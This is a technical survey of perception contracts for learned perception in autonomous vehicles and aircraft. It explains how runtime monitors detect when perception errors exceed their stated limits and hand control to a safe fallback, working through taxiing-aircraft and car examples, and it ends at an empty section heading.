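# Detecting when a perception system breaks its error limits, and handing control to a safe fallback

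## Perception contracts and what it means to break one

Many robots, driverless cars and aircraft steer by learned perception. A neural network turns a camera image into a few numbers, such as the distance to the centre of the lane, and a controller acts on them. Engineers can prove a good deal about the controller but very little about the network, so a safety proof for such a machine usually assumes that the network's numbers stay within some stated distance of the truth. A perception contract is a precise version of that assumption. When an output falls outside the contract, the proof no longer covers the machine. Because the machine may be moving at speed by then, its designers have to decide in advance how it will detect this and what it will do next.

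### The loop and the contract

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state, $x$, is the list of quantities that fix how it will move next: for a car, its position and heading, and perhaps its speed. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, lay out the loop for a car that keeps its lane. A camera takes an image, which depends on the state and also on the environment $e$ (light, road surface, lane markings). A network called LaneNet picks out the lane markings, and further code fits curves to them and works out the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. The controller $g$ turns these two numbers into a steering angle, and the dynamics $f$ give the next state. If $h$ stands for the camera and the perception module together, one turn of the loop is

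$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, g(h(x_t, e))).$$

Engineers usually have $f$ and $g$ in a form they can analyse, but nobody has a formula for how the environment affects $h$, or can specify in terms of pixels what $h$ should do. Hsieh and colleagues point out that a "lane" is hard to specify by thresholds on pixel intensity, whereas the requirement on the whole car, to stay between the lines, is clear.

The contract works backwards from that clear requirement to a specification for the network. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a compact definition. Take a set $R$ of safe states that the loop never leaves as long as perception is perfect (an invariant set), and a set $E'$ of environments. A perception contract is a map $M$ that assigns to each state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of allowed outputs, subject to two conditions:

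- Conformance: for every state $x$ in $R$ and every environment $e$ in $E'$, the output $h(x,e)$ lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: for every state $x$ in $R$, whichever output in $M(x)$ the controller receives, the next state is again in $R$.

Safety then follows by induction. If the state starts in $R$, the output lies in $M(x)$ by conformance, the next state lies in $R$ by correctness, and the same step applies again. The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals. Correctness involves only $f$, $g$ and $M$, so conformance is the only claim about perception that needs to be justified.

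Enlarging $M(x)$ makes conformance easier but correctness harder, because the controller must cope with a wider range of outputs. Hsieh and colleagues computed the largest set of outputs, around a centre fitted to data, that kept the vehicle safe, and then counted how often the real network's outputs fell inside it. The match was over 90% under favourable conditions, but the safe sets fitted the network poorly in some parts of the state space.

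In practice $M(x)$ is often a ball around a central value. When that centre is the true value, the radius is the error limit, which is the largest difference between the true and estimated state that the contract allows. This limit may vary with the state. A contract violation is then any moment when the perception error exceeds the limit.

### Conformance is a measurement

Correctness can have a proof in the ordinary sense. Conformance can't, because there is no formula for what low sun on a runway does to a network's output, and all anyone can do is sample. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, did this for an aircraft that lands by camera. They drew states and lighting conditions at random in a simulator, ran the real perception code on each, and measured the fraction $\hat p$ of outputs that fell inside $M(x)$. A standard inequality bounds how far the true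 fraction $p$ can lie below the measured one: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for $n$ samples. To certify 90% with a gap of one percentage point and a 0.1% chance of being wrong takes about 34,000 samples. They drew 40,000 and measured 92.4%. (Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract fixed before the sampling, and they fitted theirs to the same samples. With this many samples the difference is probably small.)

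So the safety argument requires every output to satisfy the contract, but only about twelve in thirteen do, even in the environments the designers chose. Outside those environments, the results are much worse. The method of Li and colleagues discards lighting conditions until it can prove correctness for the rest. Some of the discarded conditions are surprising, because the ambient light was nearly normal but the sun was at an angle where glare washed out the runway features the network uses. When they simulated ten landings in the discarded conditions, eight broke the safety requirement. In a second case study, of a drone flying through gates, 19 of 20 runs in discarded conditions failed. They also concede that their guarantee makes sense only if the conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples.

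A contract therefore always comes with conditions. The stated conditions in which a system is meant to work are its operational design domain, and Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, compute that domain and the contract together. They use a slightly different correctness condition, which requires a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity, to keep falling until the aircraft is close to its reference path, for any outputs the contract allows. Using Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare, they found a region of light levels and snow cover in which the landing is stable. But light and snow capture little of how conditions at an airport can vary, and a condition left out of the analysis can still break conformance.

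Even methods designed to tolerate perception errors can fail when the contract does not match the perception module's behavior. Miao and colleagues tested 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended unsafely, using a contract learned from data to correct the perception output during the drive. The correction kept 33 of them safe. They attribute the other 12 failures to places where the learned contract did not conform to the module's actual behavior.

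### A taxiing aircraft in the rain

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives an example simple enough to illustrate the whole subject. In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, an aircraft taxis down a runway at about 5 m/s and must stay within 6 m of the centreline. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error (the angle between its heading and the runway), while onboard sensors measure its speed. The network was trained on 40,000 labelled images, all from clear mornings.

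The error limit is 1.3 m in distance and 7 degrees in heading, the same in every state. If the aircraft is truly $y$ metres from the centreline with heading error $\theta$, the contract is

$$M(y,\theta) = \{(\hat y,\hat\theta) : |\hat y - y| \le 1.3\ \text{m},\ |\hat\theta-\theta| \le 7^\circ\}.$$

Sinha and colleagues call an estimate "reliable" when its error is inside the set and speak of a "perception fault" when it is outside. This is equivalent to keeping or breaking a contract, though they don't use that word. Their controller ensures correctness by planning a few seconds ahead at every step and accepting only plans that keep the aircraft on the runway for every error within the limit. Conformance depends on the network, and therefore on the clear-morning images it was trained on.

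Twenty simulated taxi runs with an ordinary tracking controller tested the effect of rain. Each run began in clear weather, and the estimates were good enough. Rain started at 20 seconds, both errors grew at once, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

If we ignore heading, the controller steers until the estimated distance from the centre is zero, so the aircraft settles off centre by the size of the error in that estimate. An error of 1.3 m leaves 4.7 m to spare, but an error of 7 m puts the aircraft on the grass, even though the controller is working as designed and the estimated distance is zero.

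### Why the machine cannot simply look

In the simulator, a violation is easy to detect by subtracting the estimate from the true state and comparing the error with the limits of 1.3 m and 7 degrees. Sinha and colleagues do this while collecting calibration data, using a supervisor that has access to the true state and triggers as soon as the error leaves the set. That supervisor isn't available on a real runway, because the map $M$ takes the true state as its input, and the true state is what the camera is there to estimate. An instrument that reliably gave the aircraft's position to well under a metre would make the check possible, but the aircraft could then steer by that instrument and would hardly need the camera.

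The speed sensors still work in the rain, but speed does not indicate sideways position. Sinha and colleagues deliberately consider only systems like this, where the measurements still available after a perception failure are not enough to reconstruct the state.

A run-time check built from a formal specification compares the running system's behaviour with a precise statement of what that behaviour should be. The statement normally refers to quantities such as position and distance. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that for systems that operate on learned representations, these quantities are often unavailable or need specialised perception modules. Someone must then check whether those modules are keeping to their own error limits.

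The remaining evidence is indirect. A monitor can use the contract to compute which true states could have produced the latest output (the output's preimage), compare sensors with each other, or score how much the current image differs from the training images. Each method measures something the monitor can compute in place of whether the contract has been broken, and its value depends on how closely the two are related.

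### Monitor, switch and fallback

In run-time assurance, the usual way to keep an unverified component safe, a monitor decides at run time whether to raise an alarm, and when it does, a switch moves control to a simpler, verified fallback controller. The original form is the simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) developed in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* because factories were keeping outdated software when a botched upgrade could stop production. Under simplex, the new software runs the plant, and a trusted safety controller takes over if the plant breaks agreed constraints. For a demonstration, Sha and his colleagues invited audience members to insert bugs into the program that was balancing an inverted pendulum. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*,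 applied the idea to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha returned to it in 2001, and Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second". For the taxiing aircraft, the fallback is to brake to a stop, because an aircraft standing still on the runway is safe without a camera. States that are safe in this way form a recovery set.

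Simplex cannot be applied unchanged to learned perception. *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration* describes its core check, which compares the plant's state with the region in which the safety controller is known to work and changes controllers if a fault appears. The check needs the plant's state, and Sha and colleagues explicitly assume that the states are observable and controllable. That assumption was reasonable when the part in doubt was new control code and the sensors were ordinary instruments, but with a camera network the state estimate itself is in doubt. A simplex monitor that relied on the camera in the rain could keep reading a distance of zero until the aircraft was in the grass. The fallback has a similar problem, since it has to work without the information that has just become unreliable.

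### Wrong outputs, violations and failures

A monitor's designer has to distinguish three easily confused events: the perception module gives a wrong output, it violates its contract, and the whole system fails, meaning it enters an unsafe state.

Wrong outputs are common, and they don't always break the contract. If the taxiing aircraft is 2 m from the centreline and the network puts it at 2.8 m, the output is wrong by 0.8 m. The contract is intact because the controller allows for errors up to 1.3 m, so an alarm would be a false alarm. Sinha and colleagues point out that state estimates are never exactly correct, so even a method that detects errors with certainty first needs a definition of "how bad is too bad", which the error limit provides.

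Violations without a failure are also common. In their landing study, Li and colleagues ran 30 new simulations within the conditions they had kept. Of the 30,000 outputs, 410 violated the contract, an average of nearly 14 per landing, yet all 30 landings met the safety requirement. The contract has to be strict enough that even the worst sequence of outputs it allows is safe, and a brief error in a harmless direction, corrected by the next good estimate, is far less dangerous than that sequence. The taxiing tests show something similar. Over 80% of the runs that Sinha and colleagues' monitor stopped would otherwise have left the runway, so up to a fifth would have been fine. They attribute this to the imperfect score behind their alarm. But alarms were rare in runs without any violation, so most of these unnecessary stops were presumably responses to real violations that would have done no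 harm. Stopping was still right, because nobody on board could have known which violations were harmless.

A system can fail even while perception keeps to its contract. Suppose a tyre bursts and the aircraft veers off the runway, while the camera estimates the veer to within 1.3 m throughout. Conformance holds, but correctness fails because its proof used the dynamics of an aircraft with sound tyres. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note that the simplex architecture deals well with software failures, but that a physical failure can change the dynamics so that the original design may not work for the damaged system. Even a perfect perception monitor would raise no alarm, and if something else triggered the fallback, it would rely on an outdated model of the brakes and steering.

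## Setting the error limit and the response deadline

A safety proof for the whole loop gives the monitor's designer two numbers to meet. The error limit determines which errors count as violations. The response deadline is the latest the fallback can start after a violation begins and still keep the machine safe. Designers have some freedom in choosing the limit, but the deadline depends mostly on physics, especially speed.

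### How large an error to allow

Sinha and colleagues' taxiing controller has to plan for every error inside the limit and keep enough room for the fallback to stop the aircraft on the runway. A wider limit therefore makes normal control more cautious, but a narrower one triggers the fallback at smaller errors.

As a rough example, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop. If the camera shows it parallel to the centreline, its true heading could still be off by 7 degrees, the error limit, which would carry it 1.5 m sideways while it brakes. The position estimate may also be off by 1.3 m. To be sure of stopping within 6 m of the centreline, the controller therefore has to keep the estimated distance from it below about 3.2 m. Doubling both error limits, to 2.6 m and 14 degrees, would lower that maximum to 0.4 m. With the doubled limits, taxiing at half the speed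 would raise it to 2.6 m.

A limit can also be so narrow that the network's ordinary errors exceed it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studied TaxiNet, the perception network in an experimental Boeing system for the same task. TaxiNet's mean absolute error was 1.185 m in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. A limit of 1.3 m and 7 degrees would be useless for that network, because its average heading error exceeds 7 degrees.

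Li and colleagues start from the data instead. They use regression to fit a central output for each state, then fit a state-dependent radius that covers a chosen share of the samples. If outputs within that radius could lead to an unsafe state, they split the set of starting states, discard the worst environments and fit again. They aimed to cover 90% of outputs for the landing aircraft but only 70% for the racing drone, whose perception was very sensitive.

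Violations of a contract fitted this way can be a poor trigger for an alarm, because many of them are harmless. In 20 safe simulated flights, 6.4% of the drone's perception outputs fell outside the contract, so a monitor that reacted to every violation would probably have interrupted every flight.

The proof sets a maximum for the error limit at any useful speed, and the network's everyday error sets a minimum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no monitor can help, and the designer needs a better network, a slower machine or a smaller operational design domain.

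### How long a violation may last

Let $F$ be the set of states from which the fallback, if started immediately, keeps the machine safe. It is smaller than the set of safe states because the fallback needs time and room to work. (Some switches use membership in $F$ directly as their switching rule.) If a violation begins at time zero, the response deadline $T$ is the earliest time the state could leave $F$.

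For the taxiing aircraft, $F$ has a simple form. Write $y$ for the distance from the centreline, $\theta$ for the angle at which the aircraft points away from it, $v$ for speed and $a$ for braking deceleration. Braking carries the aircraft $v^2/2a$ along its heading, and so $v^2\sin\theta/2a$ sideways. The fallback succeeds if

$$y + \frac{v^2 \sin\theta}{2a} \le 6\ \text{m}.$$

Until the brakes come on, $y$ grows at the rate $v\sin\theta$. If the aircraft has a margin of $m$ metres to the 6 m bound when the violation begins, then

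$$T = \frac{m}{v\sin\theta} - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

The speed of 5 m/s and the 7-degree limit come from the simulation study. The braking rate of 1 m/s² and the starting position 2 m off centre, which leaves 4 m of margin, are assumptions. The aircraft may already point 7 degrees off when the violation begins, because the contract allows an error of that size. It then drifts sideways at 0.61 m/s and would reach the bound in 6.6 s without braking. It drifts 1.5 m while braking, so braking must begin before it has drifted the other 2.5 m, which gives a deadline of about 4.1 s.

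Raising the speed hurts twice, because the aircraft drifts faster and also takes longer to stop:

| Speed (m/s) | Sideways drift (m/s) | Margin used in braking (m) | Response deadline (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Above about 8.1 m/s, even an instant alarm would come too late from that position and heading, so the calculation also gives a speed limit.

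The 4.1 s deadline is an example and should not go into a specification. It assumes that the heading stays at 7 degrees, but a controller that receives a wrong heading will steer by it and may turn the aircraft further. At 14 degrees the deadline falls to 0.8 s. A real specification has to use the worst heading the controller could produce during a violation. Limiting how fast the controller may turn the aircraft could extend the deadline considerably.

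The alarm also must come before the deadline, to leave time for the system to respond. If the system takes 0.5 s to confirm an alarm and 0.3 s to switch controllers and build up brake pressure (again, assumed values), the alarm has to come within 3.3 s of the start of the violation.

Confirming a failure before responding is worth some delay. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a run-time guard that checks each image, reads the camera again if the check fails, and aborts after a set number of failures in a row. On their test set, 17.9% of images failed. If failures were independent, all five images in a group of five would fail in about one group in 5,400. At an assumed ten images a second, five readings take half a second. Real failures tend to come in runs because successive images of the same wet runway look alike, so false alarms would be more common than this estimate. Similarly, in *OT-DETECT*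 (2026), which concerns attacks on control systems, a higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the guaranteed detection time.

The proof of Sinha and colleagues requires the alarm no later than the first time step at which the error exceeds the limit. At each step, the controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan that share their first command. If the alarm comes at the next step, the aircraft has already carried out that command and can continue with the fallback plan, which was made from the last good estimate. If the alarm comes later, the controller has already planned from a bad estimate, so the stored fallback has a bad starting point too. The aircraft may still have seconds to spare, but the proof no longer covers it. A designer who wants to use those seconds has to prove separately that starting the fallback late is safe. That is fairly easy when the fallback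 is to brake in a straight line and much harder for a drone that must find a place to land.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines a related quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval, as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. In the taxiing example, this is the 6.6 s the aircraft takes to drift to the bound. Detection and reaction must both fit within this interval, whereas the response deadline is the last moment the reaction can begin.

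Braking from 5 m/s takes 5 s, and subtracting that from 6.6 s would leave only 1.6 s to respond. The true deadline is 4.1 s, because the aircraft slows as it brakes and covers only half the sideways distance it would have covered at full speed. The simple subtraction therefore errs on the safe side here. The standard starts timing at a fault, but rain on a runway doesn't break any component, so for learned perception, timing has to start when the error exceeds its limit.

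### The weakest assumption that keeps the loop safe

An error limit treats all errors of the same size alike, although only some of them lead to a bad steering command. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive a specification that depends on the commands. They model the controller and the aircraft as a finite-state machine in which perception may return any output. A state is an error if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centreline or points more than 35 degrees away from it. An algorithm works backwards from the error states and rules out every output after which perception could no longer prevent an error. The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that the modelled system is safe if and only if the perception module satisfies it.

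The coarsest model has three bands for position and three for heading. If an aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centreline and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, it has to turn left, so the acceptable estimates are exactly those that make the controller turn left. An estimate that puts the aircraft in the centre band with the correct heading does this, so a position error of more than 10 m can be harmless. But if the aircraft is at 2.8 m and 12 degrees and the estimate is 2.6 m and 11 degrees, the controller goes straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. An error limit of 1.3 m and 7 degrees would reject the harmless estimate and accept the dangerous one, although the wide bands exaggerate the contrast.

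These rules refer to the true state, which a monitor doesn't have. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute another assumption that uses only the estimates, and propose it as a run-time monitor. From a known start, the monitor can track the aircraft by dead reckoning, because the estimates determine the commands and the model converts the commands into a position. It trips when the next command would take the modelled aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. The monitor needs very little computing. The coarsest version has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach, compared with 99 for the model of controller and aircraft. With 101 position bands, the monitor has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model, and took 82 seconds to generate.

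A monitor that works without the true state needs a stricter assumption. For some systems, no sequence of estimates could guarantee safety, so no such monitor exists. Combining the model with error frequencies measured on 11,108 images showed how often the taxiing monitor would trip. The probability of a trip approached 1 as the run grew longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

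A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either safety requirement in the model, but the model leaves out two things that matter on a runway. An abort ends the run at once, with no stopping distance, so a designer would have to add the response deadline separately. The model also counts any heading in the middle band as straight, although a real aircraft pointing 11 degrees off at 5 m/s drifts almost a metre each second. Like a simplex monitor that relies on the camera, this one would raise no alarm if the camera kept reporting "centred and straight".

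### Failures that matter to the task

A perception failure may not matter to what a car is about to do. A car that misses another vehicle is in danger if its planned path crosses that vehicle's, but not if the two are moving apart. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much a failure matters to the car's plan, so that only serious failures trigger a safety manoeuvre.

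Their method starts after a separate detector has found a failure and identified its type. A generator builds plausible alternatives to the perceived scene. If the radar saw an obstacle that the camera missed, for example, the alternative scene contains it. A prediction network then samples possible futures for both scenes, and each future receives a cost that rises as the car gets into more danger. Let $A$ be the cost in the perceived scene and $B$ the cost in the plausible one. The risk is

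$$R = \Pr(B > c \mid A \le c),$$

where the threshold $c$ is a high quantile of $A$, such as the 99th percentile. The threshold therefore adapts to the scene. If a vehicle that the car perceives correctly is already cutting in, $c$ is high, and a small error about a distant cyclist raises no alarm. The alarm comes when a lower bound on $R$ exceeds 0.9. This bound holds however $A$ and $B$ depend on each other, which is useful because the method can sample each cost but not the two jointly.

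Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated driving scenarios with injected failures, 24 of which ended in a collision. Their best setting raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 and in only five of the other 76. A rival method, which assumes that all road users steer towards a collision, caught 23 of the 24 but raised an alarm in more than 90 of the 100 scenarios. The gain in precision is large, but they picked the best of several settings on the same scenarios. The statistical guarantee also doesn't cover their best result, which they got at the 99th percentile. The published bound needs about 15,000 samples per scene to certify anything at that percentile, and they used 1,000.

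The alarms came 4.7 s before the collision on average, but the median was 3.0 s. Assuming a car brakes at 6 m/s² from 100 km/h, it needs 4.6 s to stop. At least half of the alarms gave less time than that, so the average is a poor guide to whether an alarm comes early enough to stop. The risk calculation took 0.29 s on average, and three quarters of that time was spent predicting trajectories.

The test also left out the time needed to detect the failure. The plausible scenes came from the simulator's true state with a little noise added, as if a detector had already diagnosed the failure correctly. In real use, the method needs at least one module that still perceives the scene correctly. The taxiing aircraft has only one camera and a speed sensor, so nothing on board could supply the alternative scene.

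## Checking the error limit without knowing the true state

On board, a monitor has the perception module's output but not the true state, so it has to use the contract backwards. The true states that would have allowed the latest output form the output's preimage,

$$M^{-1}(\hat y) = \{x : \hat y \in M(x)\}.$$

As long as perception conforms to its contract, the true state $x$ is in the preimage, because conformance means that $\hat y$ lies in $M(x)$, which is the condition for membership. For the taxiing aircraft, the preimage contains every state within 1.3 m of the estimated position and 7 degrees of the estimated heading.

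One preimage cannot show a violation of the error limit, because almost any output fits some state. For example, if the camera puts the aircraft on the centreline, the aircraft could well be there. A series of outputs is more informative, because the aircraft can move only a limited distance between outputs.

### Carrying the set forward

The monitor keeps a set $X_t$ of states that the machine could be in. At each step it carries the previous set forward through the dynamics $f$ with the known command $u$, allowing for every disturbance $w$ within stated bounds $W$. It then keeps only those states that are also in the preimage of the new output:

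$$X_t = \{f(x,u,w) : x \in X_{t-1},\ w \in W\} \cap M^{-1}(\hat y_t).$$

If the dynamics bounds hold and perception errors have stayed within the contract's limits, the set contains the true state at every step, so it cannot be empty. As long as the dynamics bounds hold, an empty set therefore proves that the errors have exceeded those limits, and the check never raises a false alarm.

Engineers call this set-membership estimation. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues trace it to a 1971 paper by Bertsekas and Rhodes. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) uses the same predict-and-intersect method for ordinary sensors with bounded noise and notes that an inconsistent reading can leave an empty set. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception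 Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) similarly proves that, when sensors are under attack, a reading outside the predicted range cannot have come from an untampered sensor.

Suppose a car's camera estimates the distance $d$ to the vehicle ahead, with an error limit of 0.5 m plus 10% of the distance. The contract allows a reading $\hat d$ when $|\hat d - d| \le 0.5 + 0.1d$, and solving for $d$ gives the preimage

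$$\frac{\hat d - 0.5}{1.1} \le d \le \frac{\hat d + 0.5}{0.9}.$$

If the error limit holds, a reading of 20 m means the true distance is between 17.7 and 22.8 m. If the car is closing at 9 to 11 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.9 to 1.1 m in the next 0.1 s, so the distance must be between 16.6 and 21.9 m. If the next reading is 27 m, the true distance should be between 24.1 and 30.6 m. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the readings broke the limit.

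A reading of 23 m passes, because its preimage (20.5 to 26.1 m) overlaps the predicted range. But the true distance could be 17 m, which is also in the predicted range. The error would then be 6 m, while the limit at that distance is 2.2 m. Any reading between 14.5 and 24.6 m would pass.

If the true distance is 17 m, the monitor's set is now wrong too, because it contains only the overlap from 20.5 to 21.9 m. Suppose the camera recovers and correctly reads 16 m a tenth of a second later. The monitor's predicted set is 19.4 to 21.0 m and the preimage of 16 m is 14.1 to 18.3 m. These don't overlap, so the alarm sounds on a correct reading. An empty set proves that a violation happened at some point, but it doesn't identify which reading was at fault.

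### Errors that the check cannot catch

The check passes whenever the machine could have taken a path consistent with every output so far. An error that grows slowly enough can therefore go undetected.

Suppose the car starts 50 m from a stationary vehicle with a correct reading and closes at 11 m/s, while its readings fall at only 9 m/s. The error passes the limit after 1.8 s. After 3 s the true distance is 17 m and the reading is 23 m, and after 4.5 s the car hits the other vehicle while the reading is still 9 m. The set is never empty, because a car that really closed at 9 m/s would have produced the same readings with no error.

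A perfect speed sensor would eventually catch that drift, but not a constant error. If the camera reads 5 m too far at 50 m, it is within its limit of 5.5 m. If the error stays at 5 m, the camera breaks the limit from 45 m inwards, but a car 5 m further back would have given identical readings.

The taxiing aircraft moves at 5 m/s with a heading within 7 degrees of the runway, so if it takes ten images a second, it moves sideways by at most 6 cm between images. Two successive position readings therefore prove a violation only if they differ by about 2.7 m, roughly twice the error limit. The earlier reading may already have been wrong by 1.3 m, so the error can reach 4 m in a single step without an alarm. A position error that grows more slowly than about 0.6 m/s may never trigger an alarm, because the aircraft itself could be drifting that fast.

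Extra sensors don't remove the problem. *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (2022) points out that the sensors within each of several groups may agree with one another, even though only some of the groups give a set of possible states that contains the true one. Only large corruptions are certain to be detectable, and this limit also matters when a monitor compares redundant sensors directly.

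A tighter error limit gives smaller preimages and a sharper check. Perception errors usually vary with the state, so *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions of low and high error and computes a separate statistical bound for each. A monitor could use these bounds without knowing which region the machine is in, by finding the allowed states in each region and combining them.

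### The bounds on motion

An empty set can also come from wrong bounds on the motion. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa, 2024) uses the same emptiness test on a simulated boat, but assumes the sensors work and checks for faults in the boat's three thrusters. Each thruster has an unknown health value between 0 and 1. Each new measurement rules out some combinations of values, and if none is left, a thruster's health has changed.

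The right thruster dropped to 20% effectiveness at 20 s, and the alarm came at 20.56 s. Storing the set as a simple box, which is quicker to compute but looser, delayed the alarm to 21 s. A set that is too small can cause false alarms, which a looser set can't. For example, when Tsolakis and colleagues ran an older formulation that ignores measurement noise, the set became empty several times on a healthy boat.

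A perception monitor that did not account for a slippery patch of runway could raise false alarms for the same reason. If a tyre bursts, the set may become empty even though the camera is working correctly. Handing control to the fallback may still be right, but the monitor would have identified the wrong component as faulty.

Restarting the check is also harder for perception. Tsolakis and colleagues reset the set to its full initial range after each detection. This works because they trust the measurements that will narrow it again, but after a perception violation those measurements are in doubt. A monitor that restarts from the latest camera output may therefore start with a set that doesn't contain the true state.

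### Learning the inverse from data

When the error limit is a formula, finding the preimage takes a little algebra. Real perception errors seldom follow a formula, so in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) train a small neural network to produce the set of possible true values directly. The network takes the machine's own state and the perceived value, and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true value with high probability. They call this an inverse perception contract.

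They tested it on a quadcopter that used a camera to estimate the position of a landing pad. A motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's own position, and most of the perception error came from poor synchronisation between the camera and that system. They trained the network on 5,000 measurements from flights with the pad at a known position. The training penalised ellipsoids that did not contain the true position. It also penalised large volumes, because a large enough ellipsoid would always contain the true position but would be useless.

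In new flights, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. (Sun and colleagues describe about 300 measurements per test, in which a single miss would already be 0.33%, so the exact figure is hard to interpret.) They then increased the camera's buffer size, which made the images lag further behind, without retraining the network:

| Buffer size | Ellipsoid misses the true position |
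|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

A change in one camera setting made misses more than 50 times as common. The network receives only the estimate and the quadcopter's state, not the image, so for a given estimate and state it produces the same ellipsoid however late or foggy the image was. An inverse contract of this kind on the taxiing aircraft would produce a larger set in rain only if the rain pushed the estimates into a range where errors had been large in training.

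Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on the miss rate. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$,

$$\text{miss rate} \le \text{training loss} + \frac{12 L_g}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}} + \epsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $p$ the number of network parameters, $L_g$ a measure of how sharply the network's results change with its parameters, and $\alpha$ a setting of the loss function. Here $N$ is 5,000 and $p$ is roughly 10,000, so the square root is about 1.4. Unless $L_g/\alpha$ is below about 0.06, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes independent samples, but measurements taken in succession along a flight path are not independent.

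The quadcopter still landed safely in all ten runs. It had to stop its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high around the pad's position. If the ellipsoid fitted inside a box of that size, the quadcopter landed at the ellipsoid's centre. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. The same procedure with a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which amounts to trusting every estimate, succeeded in one run out of ten. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Nothing guarantees that the next measurement will be more accurate, so in principle the quadcopter could keep measuring until its battery ran out.

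The calculation took about 3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so speed is not an obstacle.

### Acting on the whole set

Miao and colleagues use the preimage to correct the controller's input without raising an alarm. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, on about 5,000 pairs of perception outputs and true states from three hours of simulated driving. For each new output, they sample the network many times and treat the resulting states as the preimage. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states.

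This is safe if the preimage contains the true state and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking hard enough for a 17 m gap is also enough for a 22 m gap. It is much less convincing for lane position, because if risk means distance from the lane centre, cars near the left and right edges can be equally risky but need opposite steering.

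Their cruise-control test had 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With the real perception module, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and these took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. The paper is dated 2026, but Miao and colleagues had a copy with the same main results online by 2024, so the experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

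They attribute the other 12 failures to lapses in conformance, meaning that the true state was outside the learned preimage. Such lapses also occurred in 8.8% of the separate test data. The failures also depended on the controller. Nine happened with a pure-pursuit controller, which steers towards a point further along the lane, and three with a controller called Stanley. The third controller, which uses a simple geometric steering rule, completed all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios safely with the same perception module and learned preimage. It probably tolerated some lapses of this kind.

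*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) chooses a command by considering the whole set of possible states. In its simulation, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s while an attacker slightly alters the camera image. At each step, a verification tool computes the range of estimates the network could have given for any original image that the attacker could have altered into the current one. The method widens this range by the network's normal error limit. A filter allows the controller's command if it is safe for every state in the widened range. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the steering command that has the best worst-case result.

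One attack drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft protected by the filter stayed on. At one point the range of possible positions extended beyond the runway edge, and the filter commanded a full right turn, which moved every possible position in the safe direction. Each step took 0.032 s with images of only 8 by 16 pixels.

The method assumes that the normal error limit, a fixed number from an earlier calibration, still holds. In heavy rain it might not, and the computed set could then miss the true state. The filter couldn't detect this. The proof also assumes that one steering direction is safe for all the endangered states in the set, so it doesn't cover a set that reaches both edges of the runway.

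### A lower bound for every monitor

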